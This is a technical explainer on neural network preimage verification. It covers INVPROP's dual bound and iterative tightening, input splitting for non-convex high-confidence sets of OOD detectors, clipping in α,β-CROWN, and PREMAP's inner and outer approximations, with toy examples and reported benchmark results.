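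This keeps track of how quantities depend on each other, which simple interval arithmetic does not. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give an example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic computes that y₁ and y₂ each lie in [−2, 2], then treats them as independent and returns [−4, 4] for their sum.

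The line that replaces an unstable ReLU depends on the sign of the ReLU's coefficient in the objective. If the coefficient is negative, a larger activation lowers the objective, so a lower bound requires a line above the ReLU. This is the upper edge of the triangle, with slope u/(u − l). If the coefficient is positive, a lower bound requires a line below the ReLU. Any line a = α·t with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 works, because the ReLU returns t ≥ αt when t ≥ 0 and 0 ≥ αt when t < 0. The slope α can be chosen freely for each unit.

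### The dual bound, term by term

Theorem 1 of Kotha and colleagues collects all this in one formula. Write Wᵢ and bᵢ for the weights and offsets of layer i, with L layers in all, and fold H and d into the last layer so that the network outputs Hf(x) + d directly. (Such folding is common practice; *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) also adds its output inequalities as a linear layer.) Let l₀ and u₀ be the limits of the input box, [z]₊ = max(z, 0) and [z]₋ = max(−z, 0). Then

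g(α, γ) = [c − W₁ᵀν₁]₊·l₀ − [c − W₁ᵀν₁]₋·u₀ − Σ νᵢ·bᵢ + Σ u·l·[ν̂]₊/(u − l)

is a lower bound on c·x over the preimage. The first sum runs over all layers and the second over the unstable units. The vectors ν come from a backward recursion that starts with ν_L = −γ at the output. At each earlier layer one computes ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀνᵢ₊₁ and then, for each unit,

- ν = ν̂ if the unit is always on,
- ν = 0 if it is always off,
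- ν = u/(u − l)·[ν̂]₊ − α·[ν̂]₋ if it is unstable.

(The theorem as printed swaps the layer and unit indices in its denominators. The derivation in the appendix settles the matter: the multiplier for the triangle's upper edge, times u − l, equals [ν̂]₊, so the slope is u/(u − l).)

The weights γ on the output constraint enter at the last layer, and the recursion carries their effect back through the network to the inputs, where it appears as W₁ᵀν₁. The coefficient on each input is the corresponding entry of c − W₁ᵀν₁. The minimum over the box is at the lower limit l₀ where this coefficient is positive and at the upper limit u₀ where it is negative, which gives the first two terms. The sum of ν·b collects the offsets, including d. The last sum is the penalty for using the triangle's upper edge instead of the ReLU itself. It is never positive, because l is negative and u positive for an unstable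 unit, and it is zero when no unit is unstable.

The toy network makes the formula concrete. For a lower limit on x, take c = 1 and use only the constraint 1 − f(x) ≤ 0, so that γ is a single number. Folding gives the last layer weights of −1 and −1 and an offset of 1. Then ν̂ = γ for both hidden units, and their slopes of 2/4 and 3/4 turn this into 0.5γ and 0.75γ. The coefficient left on x is 1 − 1.25γ, the offsets contribute 0.25γ, and the two relaxations cost 1.75γ. The bound is

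g = −2·|1 − 1.25γ| − 1.5γ.

At γ = 0 this lower bound equals −2, the edge of the domain. It rises to −1.2 at γ = 0.8, which is the value of the linear program, and falls for larger γ. At γ = 2 it is −6, which is valid but useless because the domain already guarantees x ≥ −2.

The upper limit on x shows how α affects the bound. With c = −1 and the constraint f(x) − 1.02 ≤ 0, ν̂ is negative for both units, so the recursion uses the lower lines. If both slopes are 0.5, the best γ gives only x ≤ 0.52. If both are 1, γ = 0.5 gives x ≤ 0.01, which is the true limit.

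INVPROP searches for good values by gradient ascent, starting from α = 0.5 and γ = 0.025 everywhere and resetting any value that leaves its permitted range. For the upper limit in the toy network, these starting values prove x ≤ 1.963, barely tighter than the domain's limit of 2. Every permitted choice gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time, and a poor search only makes the bound looser. Strong duality for linear programs guarantees that the dual's optimum equals the linear program's. Other multipliers in this family of methods also give sound bounds at any permitted value. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on feedback systems with neural components, notes that this holds for any β ≥ 0 when β enforces a choice between on and off for a hidden unit.

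With γ = 0, every ν is zero and the formula returns the smallest value of c·x on the input box, which is already known. A second version of the theorem bounds the input of a hidden unit instead of c·x, where γ = 0 gives the ordinary bound-propagation result. Kotha and colleagues therefore call their method a strict generalisation. Because γ = 0 is always allowed, the best INVPROP bound for a hidden unit is never worse than the best ordinary bound computed from the same limits.

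The dual can also prove that a preimage is empty. Suppose we require the toy network to output −1 or less, which it never does. With both slopes at zero, the lower bound on x becomes γ − 2, and γ can grow without limit. Once γ exceeds 4, x would have to be greater than 2, but no input in the domain is. For a detector, the same kind of contradiction would prove that no input in the domain reaches the confidence threshold.

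### Why the hidden limits need repeated tightening

The formula gives tight bounds only if the limits l and u of the hidden units are tight. Kotha and colleagues use the toy network to show how much these limits depend on the output constraint. The first hidden unit's input is x. The constraints before the ReLU, taken alone, limit this input to [−2, 2]. The constraints after the ReLU, taken alone, limit the unit's output to at most 1.02, because the other unit's output is never negative. The input can then be anything in (−∞, 1.02], since every negative input gives an output of zero. The two ranges overlap in [−2, 1.02], but using all the constraints together gives [0, 0.01], which is about 300 times narrower.

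The narrow interval comes from exact reasoning about the two ReLUs. The relaxation approaches it in rounds, each of which recomputes the triangles from the limits of the round before:

| Round | Lower limit on x | Upper limit on x |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.0137 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.0041 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.0017 | 0.01 |

After the first round, the second unit's input lies in [−0.2, 1.01] instead of [−1, 3], and both triangles are much thinner. After the second round, its input is certainly positive, so the unit is always on and no longer needs a relaxation. From then on, each round more than halves the remaining error, though the lower limit never quite reaches 0.

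Ordinary bound propagation computes all the limits in a single sweep from front to back, without such a loop, because each layer's limits depend only on the layers before it. An output constraint makes every layer's limits depend on those of every other layer. For example, to bound a unit in the second layer, INVPROP passes from the output back through the fourth and third layers. The relaxations in those layers depend on limits that improve when the second layer's limits do.

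The algorithm starts with limits from forward propagation, which take little compute. Each round then works from the last hidden layer towards the input, optimising the lower and upper limits of every unit separately, each with its own α and γ. A GPU processes all units in a layer in parallel. At the end of each round, the algorithm optimises the bounds on c·x for all chosen directions, and it stops when these bounds hardly improve any more.

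Kotha and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tightening on a control problem in which a small neural network controls a simple moving object (a "double integrator"). The preimage is the set of states from which the object enters an obstacle after a given number of steps. For ten steps, the combined network has 21 layers. The tightening reduced the total width of the limits in its second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude, and the volume of the over-approximation by four orders of magnitude.

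INVPROP's final over-approximation had 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage. The ratio for ReBreach-LP, the best earlier method available, was 4,021, even though it split the input domain into pieces and INVPROP did not do so here. INVPROP took 18 seconds and ReBreach-LP took 43. Both ratios are estimates because the volumes were estimated from a million random samples, but the sampling does not affect the guarantee that the over-approximation contains the whole preimage.

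On a second control problem, a quadrotor with six state variables, INVPROP bounded only the three position coordinates, using two directions for each. Kotha and colleagues report a volume 257 times smaller than that of ReBreach-LP with 15,625 partitions, but the volumes they list, 0.0000249 and 0.064, differ by a factor of about 2,570. The improvement is large by either figure, though six directions are very few.

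### Depth, memory and dimension

The time INVPROP takes to refine all hidden limits grows with the square of the network's depth, because in every round it passes through the whole network from output to input once for each layer. Ordinary forward verification also runs a separate backward pass for each layer when it computes tight hidden limits, an approach that Li and colleagues, in their tutorial, call the simplest and tightest. The linear dependence on depth that Kotha and colleagues give for ordinary verification is therefore a little too favourable to it. Its passes do take less time in total, because they start at the layer being bounded instead of at the output, and so cover about half as many layers, and because they are made only once, while INVPROP repeats its passes until the bounds settle. One way to reduce INVPROP's running time is to apply the output constraint only to the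 layers closest to the output.

INVPROP can also need a lot of memory. Each limit has its own set of slopes α, so a network with N unstable units can need up to 2N² slopes, which is 320,000 for 400 units and 20 billion for 100,000. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, who divided α,β-CROWN's computations between two graphics processors, found that in its most thorough mode the slopes for individual units filled the memory, rather than the network's weights. They measured ordinary verification, in which a unit's limits involve only the layers before it, whereas INVPROP also needs slopes for the layers after it.

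Adding directions takes little extra computation, at least in few dimensions. The hidden limits don't depend on c, so INVPROP computes them once and shares them among all directions, and each further direction requires only one more optimisation at the end. If the reference region R is a polytope, claim A requires only the directions perpendicular to its faces, because H lies inside R exactly when it lies on the inner side of every face.

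A box needs 2d directions, which is a manageable 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, but it fits rounded shapes worse as d grows. The smallest box around a ball has 1.9 times the ball's volume in three dimensions, 12 times in six and about 400 times in ten. The number of evenly spread directions needed to follow a curved surface closely grows exponentially with d.

Directions that combine two coordinates are an intermediate option. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to limit hidden units and notes that richer sets of directions give tighter polytopes but require more computation. For the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, there are nearly 19 million directions of the form ±xᵢ ± xⱼ. Kotha and colleagues let the choice of directions depend on the application.

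*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, by Marzari and colleagues, argues that the #P-hardness of the exact problem fundamentally limits how far provable methods scale. For INVPROP, this limits tightness more than running time. With a fixed number of rounds, gradient steps and directions, its running time grows only polynomially with network size, and its answer is always sound. But the hardness result suggests that no efficient method of this kind will be close to the true preimage for every network.

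### What α,β-CROWN adopted

α,β-CROWN is an open-source verifier that has won the annual international competition for such tools repeatedly. It combines backward bound propagation with a search that divides undecided problems into smaller ones. Kotha and colleagues extended it so that it can use output constraints when it tightens hidden limits, which the original could not do.

The extension also helps with forward problems. To prove that no small change to an image alters its class, a verifier may assume that the class has changed, which is an output constraint, and look for a contradiction. On four networks trained on MNIST digits, with 50 images each, α,β-CROWN verified 149 of the 200 cases without output constraints and 154 with them. The average time fell from 5.4 seconds to 1.0 on one network and rose from 6.7 to 8.7 on another.

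In a harder test, Kotha and colleagues used an object-detection network with 167,000 units and applied the constraint only to the last two hidden layers. The standard tool could not settle 116 cases immediately. It verified 48 of them within five minutes each, and the extended tool verified six more. These gains are far smaller than those on the control problems, probably because a robustness proof starts from a tiny box around one image, so the input alone already gives useful limits. In a preimage problem, the input may be anything in the domain, and most of the information comes from the output.

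Users of α,β-CROWN can also state claim A as a forward property. "If the confidence is high, the input lies in R" means the same as "the confidence is low or the input lies in R", and the tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to enter such alternatives. The verifier accepts a piece of the domain once it can prove that one of the alternatives holds throughout it. INVPROP's weighted sum is more flexible. In the toy network, consider the claim that f(x) ≥ 1 implies x ≥ −1.2. Neither "f(x) < 1" nor "x ≥ −1.2" is true on all of [−2, 2]. But the sum

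x + 1.2 + 0.8·(1 − f(x))

is never negative there, and INVPROP can prove this in one pass. At every point where f(x) is at least 1, the last term is zero or negative, so x + 1.2 cannot be negative.

### Using output constraints to shrink the domain

In practice, verifiers usually compute the limits on hidden units once, at the start, and keep them. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that hidden units usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so the improvement from updating all their limits in each of thousands of subproblems doesn't justify the computation. Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, uses output constraints to improve the limits with less computation.

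Backward propagation already produces a linear function of the input that lies below the output quantity in question. If that quantity must be zero or negative, so must the linear function, which gives an inequality on the input. The verifier can discard inputs that violate this inequality. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all remaining inputs, using a closed-form formula for each coordinate. "Complete clipping" keeps the exact remaining region and recomputes the bounds of selected hidden units over it.

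Suppose two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the inequality is x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1. Relaxed clipping reduces the range of x₂ to [0, 0.5] and leaves x₁ unchanged. This lowers the upper bound on a hidden unit that receives x₁ + x₂ from 2 to 1.5. Complete clipping finds the true maximum over the triangle that the inequality allows, which is 1.

For a single inequality, complete clipping solves a dual problem with one multiplier β ≥ 0, which plays the same role as γ in INVPROP. The dual function is concave and piecewise linear, so sorting the points where its slope changes gives the exact optimum without gradient steps. Complete clipping saves computation by reusing linear functions that the verifier has already computed. INVPROP instead adjusts the relaxation of every ReLU it passes through for each bound, which is slower but can give tighter results.

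In an example with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, Zhou and colleagues report that a full recomputation of the hidden limits took 10 seconds per subproblem, while an update after relaxed clipping took 0.3 seconds. On a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, however, complete clipping took longer than relaxed clipping (2,846 seconds compared with 1,194), even though it needed fewer subproblems.

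Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, address a weakness that INVPROP shares with most bound propagation. The triangle relaxation treats each unit separately, so it allows combinations of activations that no input produces. Repeated tightening shrinks the triangles but does not remove this flaw. An inequality that involves several units can exclude such combinations. Shmuel and Katz generalise the INVPROP theorem for hidden units from ReLU to other activation functions, and use it to compute how tight these joint inequalities can be.

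They select two or three units, which gives 4 or 20 combinations of signs to bound, and add the results to the Marabou verifier. On 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks, the extended tool solved 301, compared with 202 for standard Marabou. A version that added joint inequalities for nearly all units solved only 94, because it spent too long computing them. All these queries concern small boxes around single images. In a preimage problem, many more units are unstable at the start, so two or three well-chosen units may help less.

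## Why the high-confidence set is non-convex, and what splitting the input space does

INVPROP encloses the high-confidence set in a single convex polygon or polytope. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and a detector trained on separate groups of data rarely has a high-confidence set with this property. Take a detector with one input x between −2 and 2 and the logit gap

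g(x) = 1 − 2·| |x| − 1 |.

The gap peaks at 1 for x = −1 and x = 1, which we can imagine as two clusters of training data, and falls with a slope of 2 on both sides of each peak. At a threshold of 0, the high-confidence set is [−1.5, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 1.5], with total length 2. Its convex hull is [−1.5, 1.5], with length 3. The approximation ratio, the size of the bound divided by the size of the true set, is therefore 1.5 even if every limit is exact. The hull also wrongly includes x = 0, where the gap is −1.

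Cutting the domain at 0 removes this error. The high-confidence set is the interval [−1.5, −0.5] on [−2, 0] and [0.5, 1.5] on [0, 2]. Both intervals are convex, so exact limits describe them fully, and the union of the two bounds has a ratio of 1. The union is sound because every input lies in at least one of the halves. Cutting the domain into pieces and bounding the set in each piece separately is called input splitting.

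This detector is also a small ReLU network, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the same identity gives the outer absolute value. Over the whole domain, the triangle relaxation allows the outputs of the first two units to sum to anything between |x| and 2. At x = 0 the sum can therefore be 1, which is its value at the centre of a cluster, so the relaxation cannot exclude 0. It gives the limits −1.5 and 1.5, the same as those of the hull, and further rounds of tightening don't change them. After the cut, one of the two units is always on and the other always off in each half, and the limits become exact.

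### Where the non-convexity comes from

If a convex high-confidence set contained two photographs, it would also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, a double exposure that resembles neither. A detector that is confident only near separate groups of data must therefore have a non-convex high-confidence set. A single convex bound fits such detectors worst, although they are the ones most worth verifying.

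The high-confidence set is non-convex partly because there are several classes. It is the union of one set per real class, each containing the inputs for which that class's logit exceeds the OOD logit by the required amount. If each class occupied a single cluster, a separate query for each class would enclose each cluster separately without splitting the input space. Kotha and colleagues instead build the maximum over the real-class logits into the network, which requires fewer queries but loses this separation. Separate queries would not separate clusters within one class, such as photographs of the same traffic sign by day and by night.

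The set for a single class can also be non-convex because of the ReLUs. In a region where no hidden unit switches on or off, the network is linear and the high-confidence inputs form a polytope. The whole set is a union of these polytopes. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that computing a preimage exactly requires splitting the input space into these linear regions, and that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units. It therefore approximates the preimage by a union of non-overlapping polytopes.

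The number of regions also depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, 200 units in the first layer correspond to 200 lines in the plane, which divide it into at most 20,101 regions, and later layers divide these further. With 200 inputs or more, the first layer alone could produce 2^200 regions. Input splitting uses far fewer pieces and computes only an approximate bound in each.

### The two-cluster experiment

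Kotha and colleagues tested input splitting on their two-cluster detector. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* uses the same detector and adds that the clusters come from two separate normal distributions and the outliers from the square [−2, 2]².

The classifier has two hidden layers of 200 units each. Kotha and colleagues bounded its high-confidence set with 40 half-planes and compared three methods:

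| Method | Input splitting | Approximation ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mixed-integer program | None | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP | None | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP | Four quadrants | 1.14 | 12.0 s |

The exact program relaxes no ReLU, so its polygon is close to the convex hull, though slightly larger because it uses only 40 directions. Its area exceeds the true set's by 47%, mostly because the polygon must be convex. The unsplit INVPROP polygon also uses 40 directions, but its area exceeds the true set's by 339%. The difference of 292 percentage points, about 86% of INVPROP's excess area, comes from the relaxation and from any imperfection in the search for the best multipliers.

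Clusters can produce a ratio of 1.47 even when they are fairly close together. Two equal discs have this ratio when their centres are about three radii apart, which leaves a gap one radius wide. The ratio rises to 3.7 when the centres are ten radii apart.

With the square cut into quadrants, INVPROP's excess fell to 14%, and it was both tighter and 130 times faster than exact optimisation over the whole square. The four quadrants together took INVPROP 3.2 times as long as the whole square. Kotha and colleagues report no exact run on the quadrants, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 14% comes from convexity.

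Splitting reduces the loss from convexity because a union of four polygons need not be convex. It also reduces the loss from relaxation because each hidden unit receives a narrower range of inputs. In a quadrant, both inputs have half their original range, so the limits on a first-layer unit are half as far apart, and the largest triangle that can fit them has a quarter of the previous area. Splitting also makes many units stable. The boundary between a first-layer unit's on and off states is a straight line, which can cross at most three of the four quadrants, so every first-layer unit is stable in at least one quadrant. The narrower ranges carry over to the second layer.

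The second benefit of splitting doesn't depend on non-convexity. In the running example used by Zhang and her co-authors, a square is divided into four parking lots, one per quadrant, and a network decides which lot a point belongs to. For a well-trained network, the preimage of each lot is roughly a square and so nearly convex. Splitting the input space still tightens the bound, because it tightens the relaxation.

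### What the experiment proved

The certificate proves that the four polygons contain every input in the square whose logit gap is at or above the chosen threshold. It does not cover inputs outside the square.

The approximation ratio has no such guarantee, because it is again estimated from a million random samples. The uncertainty is small in two dimensions. If the high-confidence set filled a tenth of the square, the standard error of its estimated area would be about 0.3% of that area, far too small to explain the differences between the three methods.

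A more important limitation is that the ratio compares the bound with the detector's own high-confidence set, not with the data. If a detector accepted every input, its high-confidence set would be the whole square, which is convex, so the verifier would achieve a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio of 1.14 shows that INVPROP closely bounded this detector's high-confidence set, but not that the detector behaves well. The evidence for that is a plot in which the ID confidence rises towards the centres of the clusters.

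To prove claim A, that every high-confidence input lies in the reference region, Kotha and colleagues would have needed to define a reference region and check the polygons against it. They did not do this, although it would have been easy. Each polygon has at most 44 corners, because 40 half-planes and the four sides of a quadrant bound it. A convex polygon lies inside a disc exactly when all its corners do, so if the reference region were two discs, one around each cluster, testing at most 176 corners against them could have completed the proof. The ratio alone is not enough to determine whether the polygons would pass, because the extra 14% might form a thin rim around each cluster or a spike that reaches into the empty space between them.

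It is also unclear whether the result concerns a logit gap of 0, as in the main text, or 90% ID confidence, as in the appendix. The released version of the benchmark compares each real logit directly with the OOD logit, which suggests a gap of 0, but the published figures may have used the other threshold.

If the polygons are proved to enclose every input with a gap of at least 0, they also enclose every input with at least 90% confidence, because those inputs have a gap of at least 1.504. If the proof covers only inputs with at least 90% confidence, an input with 80% confidence could lie anywhere in the square.

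Kotha and colleagues describe the experiment as a simple proof of concept for verifying "some calibration properties", which is fair because the result covers one small detector with two inputs.

### Where to cut

A cut reduces the loss from convexity only if it passes between parts of the high-confidence set. In the one-dimensional example, any cut between −0.5 and 0.5 separates the two intervals. A cut at 1 gives the pieces [−2, 1] and [1, 2], where the hulls of the high-confidence inputs are [−1.5, 1] and [1, 1.5]. Their total length is 3, the same as without a cut.

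In the plane, the direction of the cut also matters. Suppose the high-confidence set is two unit squares centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Their hull has area 3. A vertical cut through the origin separates the squares and reduces the area of the bound to 2, which is exact. A horizontal cut through the origin halves both squares, but the bound in each half of the domain must still span the gap between the squares, so the total area stays at 3.

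Some shapes need many cuts before their convex hulls fit closely. The hull of a ring with an inner radius of 1 and an outer radius of 2 has 1.33 times the ring's area, because it fills in the hole. Cutting the ring into quadrants lowers this ratio to 1.12 but not to 1, since each quarter still curves inwards on one side.

Even when a cut separates the clusters, the relaxation can still be loose at first. If the cut in the one-dimensional example is at 0.3 instead of 0, both first-layer units are still unstable on the left piece, [−2, 0.3]. The first round of bounds gives an upper limit of 0.03 on the high-confidence inputs there, although the true limit is −0.5. The second round lowers it to −0.46. Both units are then stable, and the third round gives −0.5. Repeated tightening can thus make up for an imperfectly placed cut, but it can never give bounds tighter than the convex hull of the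 high-confidence inputs in the piece. INVPROP therefore cuts only when further tightening hardly helps.

Zhang and colleagues criticise INVPROP for having no strategy for choosing its cuts. Their own method repeatedly selects the piece where the approximation and the true preimage differ most in volume, then chooses an input coordinate to cut. With an improved rule for choosing the coordinate, their method needed on average 49.7% of its predecessor's computation time to reach the same precision. The most direct rule is to try every coordinate and keep the cut that helps most. Each trial requires a bound for both halves, so this takes four bound computations for a two-dimensional input but 1,568 for an image with 784 pixels.

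Volume is a sensible objective for describing a preimage, but for proving claim A it can direct effort to the wrong parts of the bound. If the reference region is [−1.6, 1.6], the unsplit bound [−1.5, 1.5] already proves claim A for the one-dimensional detector, although a third of the bound is excess. If the reference region is [−1.6, −0.4] ∪ [0.4, 1.6], the same bound does not prove claim A, and the input space must be split near 0. Only the parts of the bound outside the reference region need tightening, however small they are.

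Cutting doesn't help in a piece where every input gets high confidence, because the piece is already the smallest possible bound. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* presents PREMAP2, an improved version of PREMAP. When PREMAP2 computes an over-approximation, it can skip the computationally intensive optimisation for any piece in which all random samples belong to the preimage. This is sound because keeping the whole piece can never exclude a high-confidence input. Discarding a piece because no sample in it had high confidence would be unsound, since the samples might have missed a small region of confident mistakes, which claim A is supposed to rule out.

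### Proving low confidence cell by cell

When the reference region is known in advance, one can avoid computing the high-confidence set by covering everything outside the reference region with small boxes, or cells, and proving that the highest logit gap in each cell is below the threshold. Each proof is an ordinary forward query. Its bounds can be tight on small cells, but not on the few large boxes that could also cover the space outside a box-shaped reference region.

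For the one-dimensional detector and the reference region [−1.6, −0.4] ∪ [0.4, 1.6], three cells are enough to prove claim A. In the middle cell, [−0.4, 0.4], the gap equals 2|x| − 1 and is at most −0.2. In the two outer cells, [−2, −1.6] and [1.6, 2], it equals 3 − 2|x| and is also at most −0.2. The gap is therefore below 0 for every input outside the reference region.

A query can fail either because the detector is confident somewhere in the cell or because the bound is too loose. Testing a few inputs in the cell may show which. If one of them has high confidence and lies outside the reference region, claim A is false, however finely the cell is cut. Otherwise the verifier cuts the cell and tries again.

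This process will eventually succeed if the gap stays clearly below the threshold outside the reference region. In the example, the gap there is at least 0.2 below the threshold and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If a cell is less than 0.2 wide and its centre lies outside the reference region, the gap can rise by less than 0.2 between the centre and the edges, so it stays below the threshold throughout the cell. Cells this small would therefore be enough even for a crude verifier that used only these two numbers. For a deep network, the provable limit on how fast the gap can change may be very large, and a verifier that relied on it would need tiny cells.

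Cells that cross the boundary of the reference region may contain inputs that the detector is right to accept. One can keep splitting cells until every cell either has low confidence throughout or lies inside the reference region, but this works only if there is a gap between the high-confidence set and the region's boundary. Alternatively, one can enlarge the reference region to include the remaining cells and prove the claim for the larger region.

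After a failed query, clipping can shrink the cell before the next cut. Suppose 2x − 1 is a linear upper bound on the gap over the cell [0, 2]. The proof fails because the bound isn't negative throughout the cell, but the bound is negative below 0.5, so any high-confidence input must lie in [0.5, 2]. A second upper bound, 3 − 2x, reduces the interval to [0.5, 1.5]. Zhou and colleagues point out that verifiers without clipping ordinarily discard these linear bounds when a proof fails.

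The cell-by-cell approach works for any reference region that one can compare with boxes, including a union of balls around the training points. It can also refute claim A, which an over-approximation of the high-confidence set cannot do. But INVPROP doesn't need a reference region in advance, so one computed bound can be used for several candidate regions.

### How the cost grows with dimension

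Splitting the square [−2, 2]² into cells with sides of length 0.1 gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, a small number for a modern verifier. The same split would give 64,000 cells with three inputs, about 4 billion with six, and about 10^16 with ten.

Splitting only where necessary reduces the number of cells. If the reference region consists of two discs of radius 0.6, only about 100 of the 1,600 cells touch its boundary, and larger cells may be enough elsewhere. But the boundary of a region in d dimensions has d − 1 dimensions, so the number of small cells along it still grows exponentially with d.

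On the quadrotor problem, ReBreach-LP divides the obstacle, rather than the input domain, into 15,625 partitions (5⁶, the number you get by dividing each of six axes into five). Partitioning made the bound's volume a thousand times smaller but raised the running time from 12 seconds to 662. INVPROP produced a far tighter bound in 214 seconds without any splitting, so better bounds can help far more than additional pieces.

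Uniform division is impossible for images. Halving both axes of a square gives four quadrants. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 axes, one for each pixel, so halving every axis gives 2^784 pieces, or about 10^236. Kotha and colleagues acknowledge that their branching strategy might not scale to higher dimensions.

A verifier can instead split the range of one pixel at a time, but each split then does little to narrow a unit's range. If a first-layer unit gives equal weight to every input, halving the range of one input narrows the unit's range by a quarter when there are two inputs, but by only 0.06% when there are 784. Twenty successive splits can produce more than a million pieces, and in each piece the unit's range is still 98.7% of its original width.

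Splitting on a single pixel also separates clusters poorly. Photographs of cats and of dogs can have almost any brightness at almost any position, so both halves of the domain would contain both animals. The loss from convexity grows with dimension. The convex hull of two discs whose centres are about three radii apart has 1.47 times the discs' combined area. For balls, the corresponding volume ratio is about 2.5 in ten dimensions and 17.5 in 784, and a real image detector has to cover many more than two groups of inputs.

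Even measuring the ratio becomes impractical. A box that covers half of each axis contains a quarter of the square but only one part in 10^236 of the space of 784-pixel images, so a million uniform samples would almost certainly all miss it.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* reports tests of a case between these extremes, in which only a patch of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels could vary in each traffic-sign image. With three colour values per pixel, this gives between 27 and 108 free inputs. The completion rates below cover only cases that at least one of the compared tools could not finish without splitting. ProbSpec, which splits only inputs, had ten minutes for each case. It completed 4% of the under-approximations for a fully connected network and 5% for a convolutional one, but none of the over-approximations, which claim A needs. PREMAP2, which splits on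 hidden units instead, completed 61% of the over-approximations for the fully connected network and 50% for the convolutional one. PREMAP2's developers ran this comparison, and the two tools differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the splitting method alone.

Input splitting remains a good choice when there are few inputs. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) describes it as adequate for low-dimensional problems such as those involving reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to control a system. In these problems, splitting on one input can substantially narrow the range of every hidden unit, whereas splitting on a hidden unit is certain to stabilise only that unit. Input splitting could therefore make a proof feasible for a detector that monitors a few sensor readings, but a detector that receives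 whole images needs a different way of dividing the problem.

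## Bounding the set from inside as well, and reaching larger networks

INVPROP was designed to compute over-approximations, which can prove claim A, that confidence is high only in the reference region. Under-approximations can prove claim B, that confidence is high throughout that region. Zhang and colleagues' method, PREMAP, computes both kinds of approximation in almost the same way.

### Two sets from one pair of bounds

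Let g(x) be the logit gap minus the threshold, so that the high-confidence set consists of all inputs with g(x) ≥ 0. Backward bound propagation over a box of inputs gives two linear functions that enclose g:

a·x + b ≤ g(x) ≤ A·x + B for every x in the box.

Where the lower function is zero or more, g is too, so these inputs provably get high confidence and form an under-approximation. Where the upper function is negative, g is too, so removing these inputs leaves an over-approximation. Each set is the box cut by one flat boundary, and each further inequality in the output set adds another cut. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)*, the forerunner of PREMAP, concentrated on the inner set and noted that finding the outer one only requires using upper bounds instead of lower ones and minimising the volume instead of maximising it.

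On the right half of the one-dimensional detector, where x lies between 0 and 2, the gap is 1 − 2|x − 1|, so the high-confidence set at a threshold of 0 is [0.5, 1.5]. The line 2x − 1 lies on or above the gap everywhere, so [0.5, 2] is an over-approximation. The gap is −1 at both ends of the interval, so any line that stays below it is at most −1 throughout, and the under-approximation is empty. Cutting the interval at 1 makes both approximations exact, because the gap is a straight line on each piece, 2x − 1 on the left and 3 − 2x on the right. This cut goes through the middle of a cluster, whereas a convex outer bound gains most from cuts between clusters.

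INVPROP can also produce an inner set by enclosing the inputs that the detector rejects and taking what is left. Without splitting, this works badly for a detector because the rejected inputs surround the clusters. Their convex hull therefore contains the clusters too, which leaves the inner set empty.

### Bound, split and repeat

One pair of linear functions is seldom tight over a large domain. In the parking example of Zhang and colleagues, the true preimage of the first lot is a square of area 1. The first three upper bounds, together with the edges of the domain, enclose an area of 1.39. PREMAP improves on this in a loop:

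1. Compute an approximation for every piece of the domain. At the start, the only piece is the domain itself.
2. Draw random inputs in each piece and estimate how much the volume of the approximation differs from that of the true preimage.
3. Take the piece with the largest difference and cut it in two.
4. Compute new approximations for both halves, and return to step 2 until the total is close enough to the true volume.

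The union of the approximations is valid after every round, so a user can stop the loop at any time and keep a sound result. In the parking example, with four pieces, the over-approximation's ratio fell to 1.09 and the under-approximation's rose to 0.96. Each took about 1.1 seconds to compute, compared with 52 minutes for an exact method.

PREMAP also uses the random inputs to tune the bounds. It adjusts the slopes of the relaxation to enlarge the inner set or shrink the outer one, whereas a robustness verifier adjusts them to improve the bound at the worst point. PREMAP measures the size of each set by the number of samples inside. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so PREMAP replaces it with a smooth score that also reflects how close each sample is to the boundary. PREMAP uses a similar score to help choose which coordinate to cut. Early on, the inner set is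 often empty whichever coordinate it cuts, as in the one-dimensional example, so volume alone would rate all the cuts equally. The smooth score reduced the number of pieces for under-approximations by 44% on average in three simulated control tasks.

The result is sound despite the sampling, because every permitted slope gives a valid bound and every choice of piece leads to a valid union. But sampling can't prove that the union covers the whole region. In one test, every pixel of an MNIST digit could change by up to 0.04, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could not determine within five minutes whether the class always stayed the same. PREMAP returned two polytopes in three seconds and estimated that they covered 100% of the region. Every input in the polytopes provably keeps its class, but because the coverage is only an estimate, this doesn't prove that every input in the region does.

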